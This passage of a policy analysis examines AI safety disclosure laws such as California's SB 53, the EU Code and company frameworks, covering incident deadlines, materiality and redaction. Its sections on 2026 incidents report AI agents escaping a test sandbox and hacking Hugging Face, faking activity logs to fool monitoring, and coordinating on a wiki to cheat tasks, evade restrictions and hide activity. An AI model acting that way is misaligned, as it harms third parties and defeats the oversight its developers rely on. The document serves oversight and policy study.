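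Anthropic can break a commitment in its policy without breaking the law. It handles legal requirements such as SB 53's in separate compliance documents, partly because the policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary rather than legal sense. If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, California could fine it for breaking its own framework only if its SB 53 compliance framework contained the same deadline. Otherwise, the main consequence would be embarrassment. About once a year, Anthropic commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, which should at least reveal a missed deadline.

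### What the safety frameworks promise

Because SB 53 fines large developers for breaking their own frameworks, its strength depends on what those frameworks promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, quotations from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement.

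Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
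| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful because it shows how much companies could improve by adopting only commitments that at least one competitor has already made. A company can reasonably object that AI is too new for nuclear power's standards, but it is much harder to argue that a rival's commitment is impractical. The difference is largest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

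Vague wording was a common problem. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Most used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. SB 53 penalises broken promises, which gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. A company that promises to stop training until outsiders confirm its safeguards work could be fined if it continues, but not if it said only that it may consider stopping.

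The scores measure written promises rather than what companies do, so a company with excellent safeguards and a short policy would score badly. The researchers also checked whether each commitment was present more than how good it was, and they acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement.

The scores are now a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced the framework that ranked first. It rewrote the policy completely in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. The rewrite added the Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals, which would help outsiders hold the company to account. But the old policy had committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard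 on its own. The SaferAI researchers had warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the industry, so the new version would not necessarily score higher.

GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to keep commitments it would not follow, but worried that others would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The SaferAI researchers had complained that some companies weakened their commitments without clear justification. Under SB 53, a large developer in California now has to publish its reasons for any material change, which makes such changes easier to notice. Anyone using the 2025 scores should first check whether the company has since published a new version of its policy.

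### What keeps the reports truthful

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a false or misleading claim about the catastrophic risk its frontier models pose, or about its handling of that risk, if the claim is material. The law also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban extends beyond the documents the law requires, so it could cover a voluntary risk report or a chief executive's interview. New York and Illinois have the same rule.

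All three states make an exception for good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows how this exception might work. The company's February account of its safeguards was wrong because nobody had considered the contractor platforms. If SB 53 applied to the models involved, Anthropic could argue that its mistake was honest. California could reply that a company relying on a filter as its main safeguard should have checked everywhere the filter was meant to run. The reasonableness requirement is important because an exception for honesty alone would have protected companies that avoided looking for problems.

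The state may not discover a misleading statement unless an employee reports it. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a substantial danger or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Courts can block a retaliatory action during the case and award legal fees to an employee who wins.

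SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious incidents. A software engineer who happened to notice that a filter was off might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law could still protect them. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or an appropriate person inside the company, so SB 53 does not protect someone who goes only to a journalist.

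Illinois includes similar whistleblower protections but leaves out California's rules on proof and temporary court orders. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

Fines are a weak deterrent in the US. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of a year's sales, while an EU fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million. A developer that expected to earn $50 million from releasing a model a month early would have little financial reason to fear a single California fine. However, a company can commit several violations, and the loss of trust from a public lawsuit could hurt it much more than the fine. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

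Regulators have also begun to use broader powers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The FTC reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that it also wanted testimony. The FTC is using its existing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need an AI law to ask whether a company's claims about its safeguards were true.

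The European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says some lawyers believe a research exemption puts such tests outside the AI Act. If they are right, the Act would not cover some of the most alarming incidents so far. Companies that see a rival investigated after disclosing an incident may also decide to reveal less. Regulators could reduce this risk by treating a failure to report an incident as more serious than the incident itself.

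### Whether SB 53 can be verified

These inquiries depend heavily on what companies have already revealed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises SB 53 for having no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying the law "does a little, not enough."

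*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after SB 53 passed, gives a more favourable account of the law, describing it as a first step that produces evidence for later policy. Because AI changes so quickly, governments may lock in bad rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims.

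But the law gives those public bodies few tools for checking what companies report. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but gives it no express power to inspect a company or demand the full assessment behind a quarterly summary. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for assessing models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They therefore accept much of the criticism, and disagree with Americans for Responsible Innovation mainly about whether a law with these weaknesses is still worth building on.

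Much now depends on how California implements the law. The Carnegie report lists several early decisions for officials, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. A strict interpretation could keep companies from satisfying the law with vague language. Some contributors have a stake in the result. Singer also helped write the California report that first proposed this approach, one member of the writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another works at Anthropic.

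Illinois addresses the criticism more directly. From 2028, an auditor with access to the unredacted documents will check each year whether a large developer has complied. California could adopt the same requirement without changing the rest of its system.

### Models that fall below the threshold

SB 53 requires its main reports only for frontier models, so a company owes none of them for a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year fell below this threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders may therefore have assumed that SB 53 covered models it does not.

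The law counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training through trial and error) or other material modification, so a company cannot avoid the law by dividing its training into stages. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for the original run and 1.5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold of 10²⁶. If the company later improves the model with another 10²⁵ operations, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ and the improved version is a frontier model.

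Anyone applying Kaplan's statement to SB 53 would need to know whether the figures include all this later training and how to treat computing power used for related work. The law does not mention, for example, the operations an older model performs to write training data for a new one. Two companies could build equally capable models and report very different totals, depending on how much of the work they did before training began.

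If a model fell below the threshold, the company would not have to cover it in its framework, publish a release report for it or include it in its quarterly summaries. The ban on false statements would also not apply to claims about that model's risks. If the company had never started training any model above the threshold, it would not be a frontier developer. Anthropic publishes system cards and Risk Reports for its models anyway, but a less open company could choose not to.

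California's whistleblower protections are broader. Employees in the relevant jobs at a frontier developer can report catastrophic dangers from any of the company's general-purpose models, including those trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois limits its definition of catastrophic risk to frontier models, so an employee there might have less protection when reporting a dangerous model below that threshold.

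The problem will probably get worse as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic's policy uses a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms as an example. At that rate, a model with the same capabilities as one that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 7 × 10²⁵ next year and fall outside all three state laws. The EU would still presume that the new model posed a systemic risk, because its threshold is ten times lower. In three years, an equally capable model would take about 7 × 10²⁴ operations and fall below the EU threshold too. The Commission could respond without changing the threshold, because it can designate models below it on other grounds.

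California has no equally quick remedy. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update its definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final version instead requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Companies can readily predict whether they will cross a computing-power threshold but, judging by Kaplan's remark about public estimates, outsiders can't easily verify it.

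A threshold based on capability would match the danger more closely, but a company might not know whether it had crossed it until training was finished, and could try to stay below it by choosing tests on which its model did poorly. Lawmakers could instead keep the compute threshold and add a second one based on spending. Anthropic has suggested $1 billion a year in research or capital spending as a possible cut-off for transparency rules. If either threshold triggered the full set of duties, the law would cover both a large developer whose models were unusually efficient to train and a well-funded start-up with no products.

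## When an unscheduled update is warranted

An unscheduled update is a disclosure that a company makes in response to new information or an event rather than on a set date. Without such updates, a company can meet every deadline and still leave readers relying on a wrong assessment for months. For example, Anthropic rated the risk from known biological weapons too low in February 2026 and corrected the rating in its next scheduled report, in August.

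### Deciding what is material

An unscheduled update is due when new information would change a conclusion that recipients rely on, whether that is the overall risk rating or a narrower claim. For example, a government may be relying on a company's claim that a filter runs on every product. If that claim is false, the government needs to know, even if the company thinks the total risk is still "low". If updates were required only when the overall rating changed, companies with broad ratings would rarely have to update anything.

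US securities law has used a similar test for decades. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Court added that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both how likely it is and how large it would be. This second rule suits AI risk well, because a one in ten chance that a bioweapon filter has stopped working matters far more than the certainty that a spam filter has.

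Small changes can also add up. Suppose a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the company loosens it five times, raising that share by one percentage point each time. No single change may seem worth reporting, but the filter now misses 6%. The company should therefore compare the current situation with its last published assessment, not with the previous week.

### Six events that can change a conclusion

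The most obvious trigger is a more capable model. Anthropic's policy requires an unscheduled public analysis in two situations, both involving such a model. One is when the company releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The duty begins at release, and a system card containing the required analysis would presumably satisfy it.

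The other rule concerns models that only staff use. Anthropic must publish within 30 days of determining that such a model's risks from misalignment or automated research could significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. If staff began using a model on 1 March and the company made its determination on 20 April, it would have until 20 May, 80 days after the first use. The policy sets no deadline for making the determination. The rule also does not cover biological weapons, although people inside a company or working for it can sometimes use models without the public filters.

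Google DeepMind's commitment is looser and covers only governments. It is quoted in a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, and it applies if a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company's term for a danger threshold, that poses "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". The company then "aims" to share relevant information with appropriate authorities where this would help safety. The company itself decides whether a model meets these conditions, and it has no deadline for sharing. It could also argue that any risk covered by a filter is mitigated, in which case the government might hear nothing until the filter failed.

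The institute found no comparable commitment at OpenAI, Meta or xAI. Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than its basic tier of protection, but the governance commitments in its current policy don't include this. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported having a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about specific kinds of risk.

A new finding about an existing model can matter as much as a new model, and the EU Code addresses this most directly. The Future of Life Institute's overview explains that companies must update their Model Reports as risks evolve. Specifically, a company must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. Those grounds could come from better tests, new tools that make the model more capable, or a near miss involving a similar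 model. The company must complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the grounds, and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. If the company is deliberately changing the model, for example through further training, it must finish the update before putting the changed version on the market.

A failed or changed safeguard can undermine an assessment even if the model stays the same. Anthropic promises either to keep its safeguards as its Risk Report describes them or to track and report noteworthy changes, "generally via subsequent Risk Reports". A filter that failed the day after a report came out could therefore go unmentioned for up to six months. Both rules for unscheduled analyses concern more capable models, so they do not cover this situation.

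A policy change warrants an unscheduled update when it alters the meaning of earlier conclusions. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, with a log of changes, while SB 53 allows large developers 30 days. But a log of changes in wording may not be enough. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel biological weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August Risk Report concluded that Anthropic's models might give such attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. Someone who saw only "threshold not met" in two successive reports could think nothing had changed. When a company changes a threshold, it should state whether its current models would have crossed the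 old one.

A decision to withhold or withdraw a model also warrants an unscheduled update, because it often means the company has found a danger that may exist in models it still sells. SB 53 does not require a release report for an unreleased model. A withdrawal is harder to hide because customers notice it. For example, OpenAI publicly explained its rollback of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much.

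### Deadlines after an incident

Incidents have the strictest deadlines, but companies have to report only certain kinds. SB 53 covers four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury.
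- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

SB 53 covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, a requirement added in a late amendment, according to the commentary *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. New York's original bill was broader. The San Francisco Public Press reported that it covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could include events that had not yet hurt anyone. New York's legislature later amended the law to follow California's more closely.

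| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The company discovers a critical safety incident | The company learns of an incident or determines that one occurred | The company becomes aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident |
| First report | 15 days; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
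| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Under the bill New York's legislature passed in 2025, the 72-hour period began when a company learned of an incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. When the governor signed the bill, her office said the period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred. That could be several weeks later if the company investigates slowly.

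In California, a company's first report only has to give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The company may amend the report later but doesn't have to. A company following the EU Code must report the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause, as far as it knows them. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

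Members of the public can also file reports through California's Cal OES portal, which matters because outsiders discovered some of the most important incidents of 2026. But the reports are confidential, so neither a researcher's report nor a company's would warn other people who might be at risk.

### A dated example

In this invented example, a company released a model in October 2026 and reported that the model gave novices little help with biological weapons in a test. On Day 0, Monday 1 February 2027, specialists repeat the test with better tools and prompts, and the uplift rises from 1.7 to 3.1, above the company's threshold of 2.8. The company has found no misuse. It is a large developer under the state laws and has signed the EU Code. To compare the company policies, suppose it has also adopted Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's commitments, and published its last Risk Report on 15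 January.

| Rule | Who must hear | By when |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York incident reports | Nobody | No duty, because a test result is not an incident |
| State release reports | Nobody | No duty unless the company releases a new or substantially modified model |
| State summaries of internal use | State offices | The next summary, if the company has reassessed the risk from its own use of the model |
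| EU Model Report | AI Office | A "reasonable" time to finish the update, then five business days; day 28 if the company confirms the update on day 21 |
| Anthropic's unscheduled analysis | Nobody | No duty, because the model is already public and the rule for internal models omits biological weapons |
| Anthropic's next Risk Report | The public | 15 July, day 164 |
| Google DeepMind's commitment | Government authorities | No date, and only if the company judges the risk unmitigated and material |

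The public could therefore wait more than five months to learn that a published conclusion was wrong. California's ban on misleading statements means the company should not repeat its old conclusion on day 1, but SB 53 has no express deadline for correcting the October report.

A company that applied the materiality test would tell the government's biosecurity specialists on day 1, strengthen the filters while it checked the result, and publish a short notice within a week or so:

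> A new test suggests that our October report underestimated how much this model could help a novice obtain a biological weapon. We no longer rely on that report's conclusion. We have tightened the filters and found no misuse so far. We will publish the confirmed result, or explain why we were mistaken, by 3 March.

The legal position would be very different if people were hurt. Suppose that on day 20 the company discovers that an attacker has used the model to make a toxin, that sixty people are seriously ill and that more of the toxin is missing. California would require the company to alert a suitable authority by day 21, and New York would require a report by day 23. The EU would require a report by day 35, or by day 30 if somebody had died.

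If the company instead discovered the plan before the attack, SB 53's 24-hour rule might not apply. The rule covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent danger, and three of the four kinds of incident require that some harm has already occurred. A sensible company would call the police anyway, but a law meant to give early warning should cover an imminent attack.

### How long outsiders waited in 2026

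| Case | When it happened | When the company knew | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | Presumably by April 2026 | 14 August, from Anthropic |
| Intrusions during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | From January 2026 | July for three, August for a fourth | 30 July for the first three, from Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | June to July 2026 | July | Attack on 16 July, from Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
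| OpenAI's agents on a German wiki | From May 2026 | Some weeks before September | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | By September 2026 | It was the company's own decision | 28 September, from OpenAI and the press |

The public learned of the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters 106 to 135 days after it ended, depending on the exact date in April. In the meantime, outsiders were still relying on the February report.

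Part of the delay is understandable, because Anthropic had about 133 million exchanges to search. The Next Web reports that the company used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff then read the remaining 62, plus 30 random transcripts from the testers.

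But the search could only show whether anyone had exploited the gap. Anthropic knew without it that the filters had been off and that outside vendors, not its own staff, had vetted the people with access. The company itself said that an attacker could probably have got hired by one of those vendors. These facts were enough to undermine the February rating. Anthropic could have announced them in the spring and published the search results later.

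In the August report, Anthropic disclosed another problem on the same platforms. An outsider had warned the company in April that a few contractors were using a stolen key to reach models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Claude Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without its biological filters. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, much faster than it told the public.

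The victim of OpenAI's best-known incident made it public. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had broken in, and OpenAI acknowledged its role five days later. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had gone to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Reuters found that the agent had been loose for a week before OpenAI noticed, according to *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days* (Moon, 2026).

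OpenAI (2026) labelled its first notice preliminary, but in it the company named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models, disclosed that it had turned off the usual filters for the test, and explained how the models had reached the internet. Industry executives wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but had not given a date. Four days later, OpenAI added that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. It had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

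According to California, OpenAI had no duty to tell the state any of this. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: nobody died or was injured, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

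The second reason is debatable. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer, whereas OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack. METR later found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This looks like deception aimed at OpenAI's own monitoring, so the remaining test is whether it demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law gives no further guidance, and a state official could reasonably decide either way.

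A duty to report might not have sped up disclosure. If OpenAI discovered its role on 21 July, a report to California would have been due by 5 August, by which time the public would have known for two weeks. According to the blogger Goryachev, the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53 and cited the incident as a reason.

A deadline would have made more difference in the German case. Reuters' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that AI agents made to DseWiki, a site for programmers. The agents used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. The site's moderator was deleting their pages in June. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. The public found out on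 4 September, when outside researchers published a report. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the incident.

OpenAI argued that the activity did not belong in a report on the Hugging Face attack because it was unrelated. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the company published no separate notice. On 28 July, OpenAI had announced that it had found no other activity as severe or as large in scale. This could be accurate, since editing an open wiki is less serious than breaking into a company's servers. But a reader might have concluded that OpenAI's agents had no record of coordinating to avoid oversight, and learning about the wiki would have changed that conclusion. OpenAI should have corrected the impression as soon as it knew about the wiki.

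A decision to withhold a model can become public early, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said it had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The press reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Customers, who learned of the problem before the planned release date, would also need to know whether staff were still using the model and whether models already on sale had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI had answered the first question for the prototype involved in the Hugging Face attack.

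### Early warnings and false alarms

A company that discloses quickly can miss incidents, as Anthropic did. On 30 July it announced three intrusions, which it later said it had found through a quick search by AI agents because it wanted to disclose promptly. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August the company found in them a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first search.

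The quick notice was still the right choice. If Anthropic had waited for the larger search, the public would have learned of the first three incidents later and other developers would have had less time to check their own tests. But readers may mistake an early count for a final one, so a preliminary notice should state what the company has searched, what it hasn't, and when it will report again. Representative Casar's office was right to ask whether the first three incidents were the only ones, since there turned out to be more.

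European cyber law requires organisations to report significant incidents in stages. Under the NIS2 Directive, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, an organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Each report needs only the detail that the organisation could reasonably have gathered by then. The European Commission's draft guidelines (2025) apply similar reasoning to high-risk AI systems, which the AI Act regulates separately from frontier models, and describe incident reporting as an early warning system. According to the law firm Freshfields, a provider that can't tell within two days whether a disruption is irreversible should send an initial report anyway.

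Some early warnings will be wrong. Suppose a company gets ten alarming preliminary results a year, and a month of checking confirms two of them. If it tells a specialist government team immediately, the team receives eight false alarms and gains a month to prepare for each of the two real dangers. That is worthwhile if the team has enough staff to read ten reports. Ten public announcements would be much worse, because people might stop paying attention before a real danger appeared, and customers might abandon a safe product. The company should therefore need less certainty to warn the government than to warn the public.

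That reasoning applies only to uncertain findings. Anthropic knew that its filters had been off, so disclosing the fault carried no risk of a false alarm, even though the harm it had caused was still uncertain. A company should not wait to disclose a fact until it has worked out the consequences.

### When the clock depends on looking

Nearly all these deadlines start when the company discovers, determines or becomes aware of something, so a company that never looks for incidents may never have to report them. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. It found three incidents, the earliest of which had happened in April and gone unnoticed for about three months. Meta also disclosed incidents after OpenAI did. Once they had a reason to search, the companies found evidence that had existed for some time.

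A company that searches for problems, even with little effort, may have to report the result, answer questions from Congress and face an investigation, while a competitor that did not look keeps a clean record. Four people told Reuters that some OpenAI investigators who wanted a wider inquiry met resistance from others inside the company, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. Whoever is right, a rule that counts the reporting deadline from discovery gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer a narrow search. Praise for candour partly offsets this. Mowshowitz had a moderately better impression of Anthropic after reading its August report, despite all the mistakes in it, because the company had volunteered so much.

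US securities law has dealt with a similar problem. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a public company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of determining that it is material. If a company discovers a break-in on Monday 1 March and decides on 8 March that it is material, it must file by Friday 12 March. The company can omit technical details that would hinder its response, and can file before it knows the full impact and amend the filing later. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

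One advantage of starting from materiality is that the company does not have to announce every intrusion, and investors receive a judgement instead of a stream of alerts. But the company also controls when it makes that judgement, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay" after discovering the incident. Anthropic's 30-day rule for internal models also runs from the company's own determination, but does not require the company to make that determination without unreasonable delay. SB 53's deadline appears to run from an earlier point, discovery. In practice, though, a company may have to decide whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" before it can know that it has discovered a reportable incident.

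The EU Code reduces the incentive not to look by requiring companies to monitor outside sources, such as news reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give users a way to report problems. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers it essential for providers to start tracking relevant information before anything goes wrong. A company following the Code could still miss a message board on an obscure German wiki, but it would find it harder to explain why it had never searched for its own agents' activity.

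Another solution is to start the clock when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief, as in New York's original wording, rather than when an internal committee reaches a conclusion. A regulator could add a fixed limit for cases where even that is disputed. For example, a company might have to send the government a confidential notice within 14 days of when it first receives credible evidence of a serious problem from any test, employee or outsider, even if it has not yet decided whether the problem is material. It could withdraw the notice if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

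## What may be withheld as commercially sensitive

A company can report a problem on time but omit important information. Anthropic removed one incident completely from its August 2026 Risk Report. According to The Next Web, the company had given its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft omitted or redacted too much. Claude wrote that the missing incident was among the most informative about the models' alignment, that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair, but did not restore the incident.

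Outsiders cannot judge a decision to withhold information without knowing the reason for it. Hiding a weakness may be sensible while it still exists, but hiding it a year after repairing it, to avoid bad press, would be much harder to defend.

### Four reasons to withhold a fact

Companies usually withhold a fact for one of four reasons: it could help competitors, it could help someone cause harm, a law or contract may forbid its release, or it could expose a private person. Each reason needs its own test because each protects different people and stops applying at a different time.

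Before withholding a fact as commercially sensitive, a company should ask what a competitor could do with it, and whether the harm to the company would outweigh the public's gain from knowing it. The harm is often temporary. A planned release date, for example, is useful to a rival only until the model comes out, so a short delay in disclosing it may be enough.

Information is too dangerous to publish if it would help attackers more than it would help people protect themselves, regardless of its effect on the company's revenue. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic withheld some weaknesses in its monitoring for safety reasons. Safety justifies withholding a weakness only until the company fixes it or attackers learn about it.

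A company has less discretion when the law forbids a disclosure. An export-control rule, for example, applies even if the public has an interest in the information. But the company should be able to name the rule and say which recipients it covers, since a rule against publishing the information may still allow the company to share it with its own government.

A name can be withheld for privacy if readers don't need to know who the person is. The person's role or qualifications are usually enough. Unlike a release date, a name may stay sensitive for decades.

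If a company labels all four kinds of information "confidential", nobody can check its decisions. For example, if it withholds details of a flaw in a bioweapon filter as commercially sensitive, a reader might reasonably object that competitors gain nothing from them and demand that the company publish them, which would help an attacker. If the company says it is withholding the details because they would help an attacker, the reader can ask when it will repair the flaw.

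Embarrassment does not justify withholding information, although it may be a common motive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that developers may be reluctant to share evidence that their internal safety practices are weak. Sharing such evidence can cost a company money because customers may leave. The commercial test should therefore count only the harm from competitors using the information, not the harm from customers learning the truth about a product. Otherwise, companies would have a stronger case for hiding worse findings.

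### What the law protects as a trade secret

A trade secret is the part of a company's sensitive information that the law protects. California's definition, which the state's Education Code (Section 89916.5) takes from its Civil Code, requires that the information have economic value because it is not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it. The owner must also make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. US federal law and the EU's trade secrets directive use very similar tests.

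A method for training a model more cheaply would easily qualify as a trade secret if the company restricted access to it. A filter's failure rate is a weaker candidate, because a rival might cite the number in an advertisement but could not use it to build a better filter. Other facts are not secret enough to qualify. Belfield points out that outsiders can often identify a large computing cluster's power source from satellite data, for example by spotting gas turbines. Trade-secret law does not stop competitors from working something out for themselves.

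A company loses its property right in a trade secret if it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). A training method can remain a trade secret after five reviewers read it under confidentiality agreements, but if the company posts the method on its website, even for an afternoon, it probably can't regain the protection.

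A company has good reason to be careful about publishing commercially sensitive information, but much less reason to withhold it from a regulator that can keep it confidential. In SB 53, the California Legislature (2025) required officials to "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets when they pass on incident reports. Anthropic's policy allows the company to withhold information even from outside reviewers if sharing it would endanger the legal right to treat it as confidential. The company expects this to be uncommon, and the exception does not cover information that is merely sensitive or might leak.

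Calling information a trade secret does not automatically exempt it from a law that requires its disclosure. Monsanto gave the US government health and safety data on its pesticides, and objected to officials using and releasing it. The US Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property, so the government may have to pay for taking them. But Monsanto had no claim to compensation for data it submitted after Congress had made clear that officials could use and disclose it. Its claim was stronger for data it submitted earlier, while the law promised confidentiality.

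xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has raised a similar issue in a lawsuit over another California law, arguing that the law forces it to give up trade secrets. As the legislature's summary of existing law in SB 53 explains, developers of generative AI had to post documentation about their training data by January 2026. The duty covers systems released since January 2022.

Both California and developers can cite the Monsanto decision. California can argue that a company releasing a new system now knows the law's conditions. A developer can reply that it chose and paid for some of its data before the legislature passed the law in 2024, when it had no reason to expect them. How sensitive a disclosure is also depends on its detail. "Licensed news articles" reveals little, but a list of every supplier and the amount of data from each could show a rival exactly what to buy.

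Companies may also want to hide the sources of their training data because copyright owners could sue. Lawsuits are costly, but the loss would come from people discovering what the company did, not from a competitor using the information, so it should not count towards a claim of commercial harm.

### The rules for redacting

The main rules on withholding differ in what they protect and in whether anyone has to consider the public's side.

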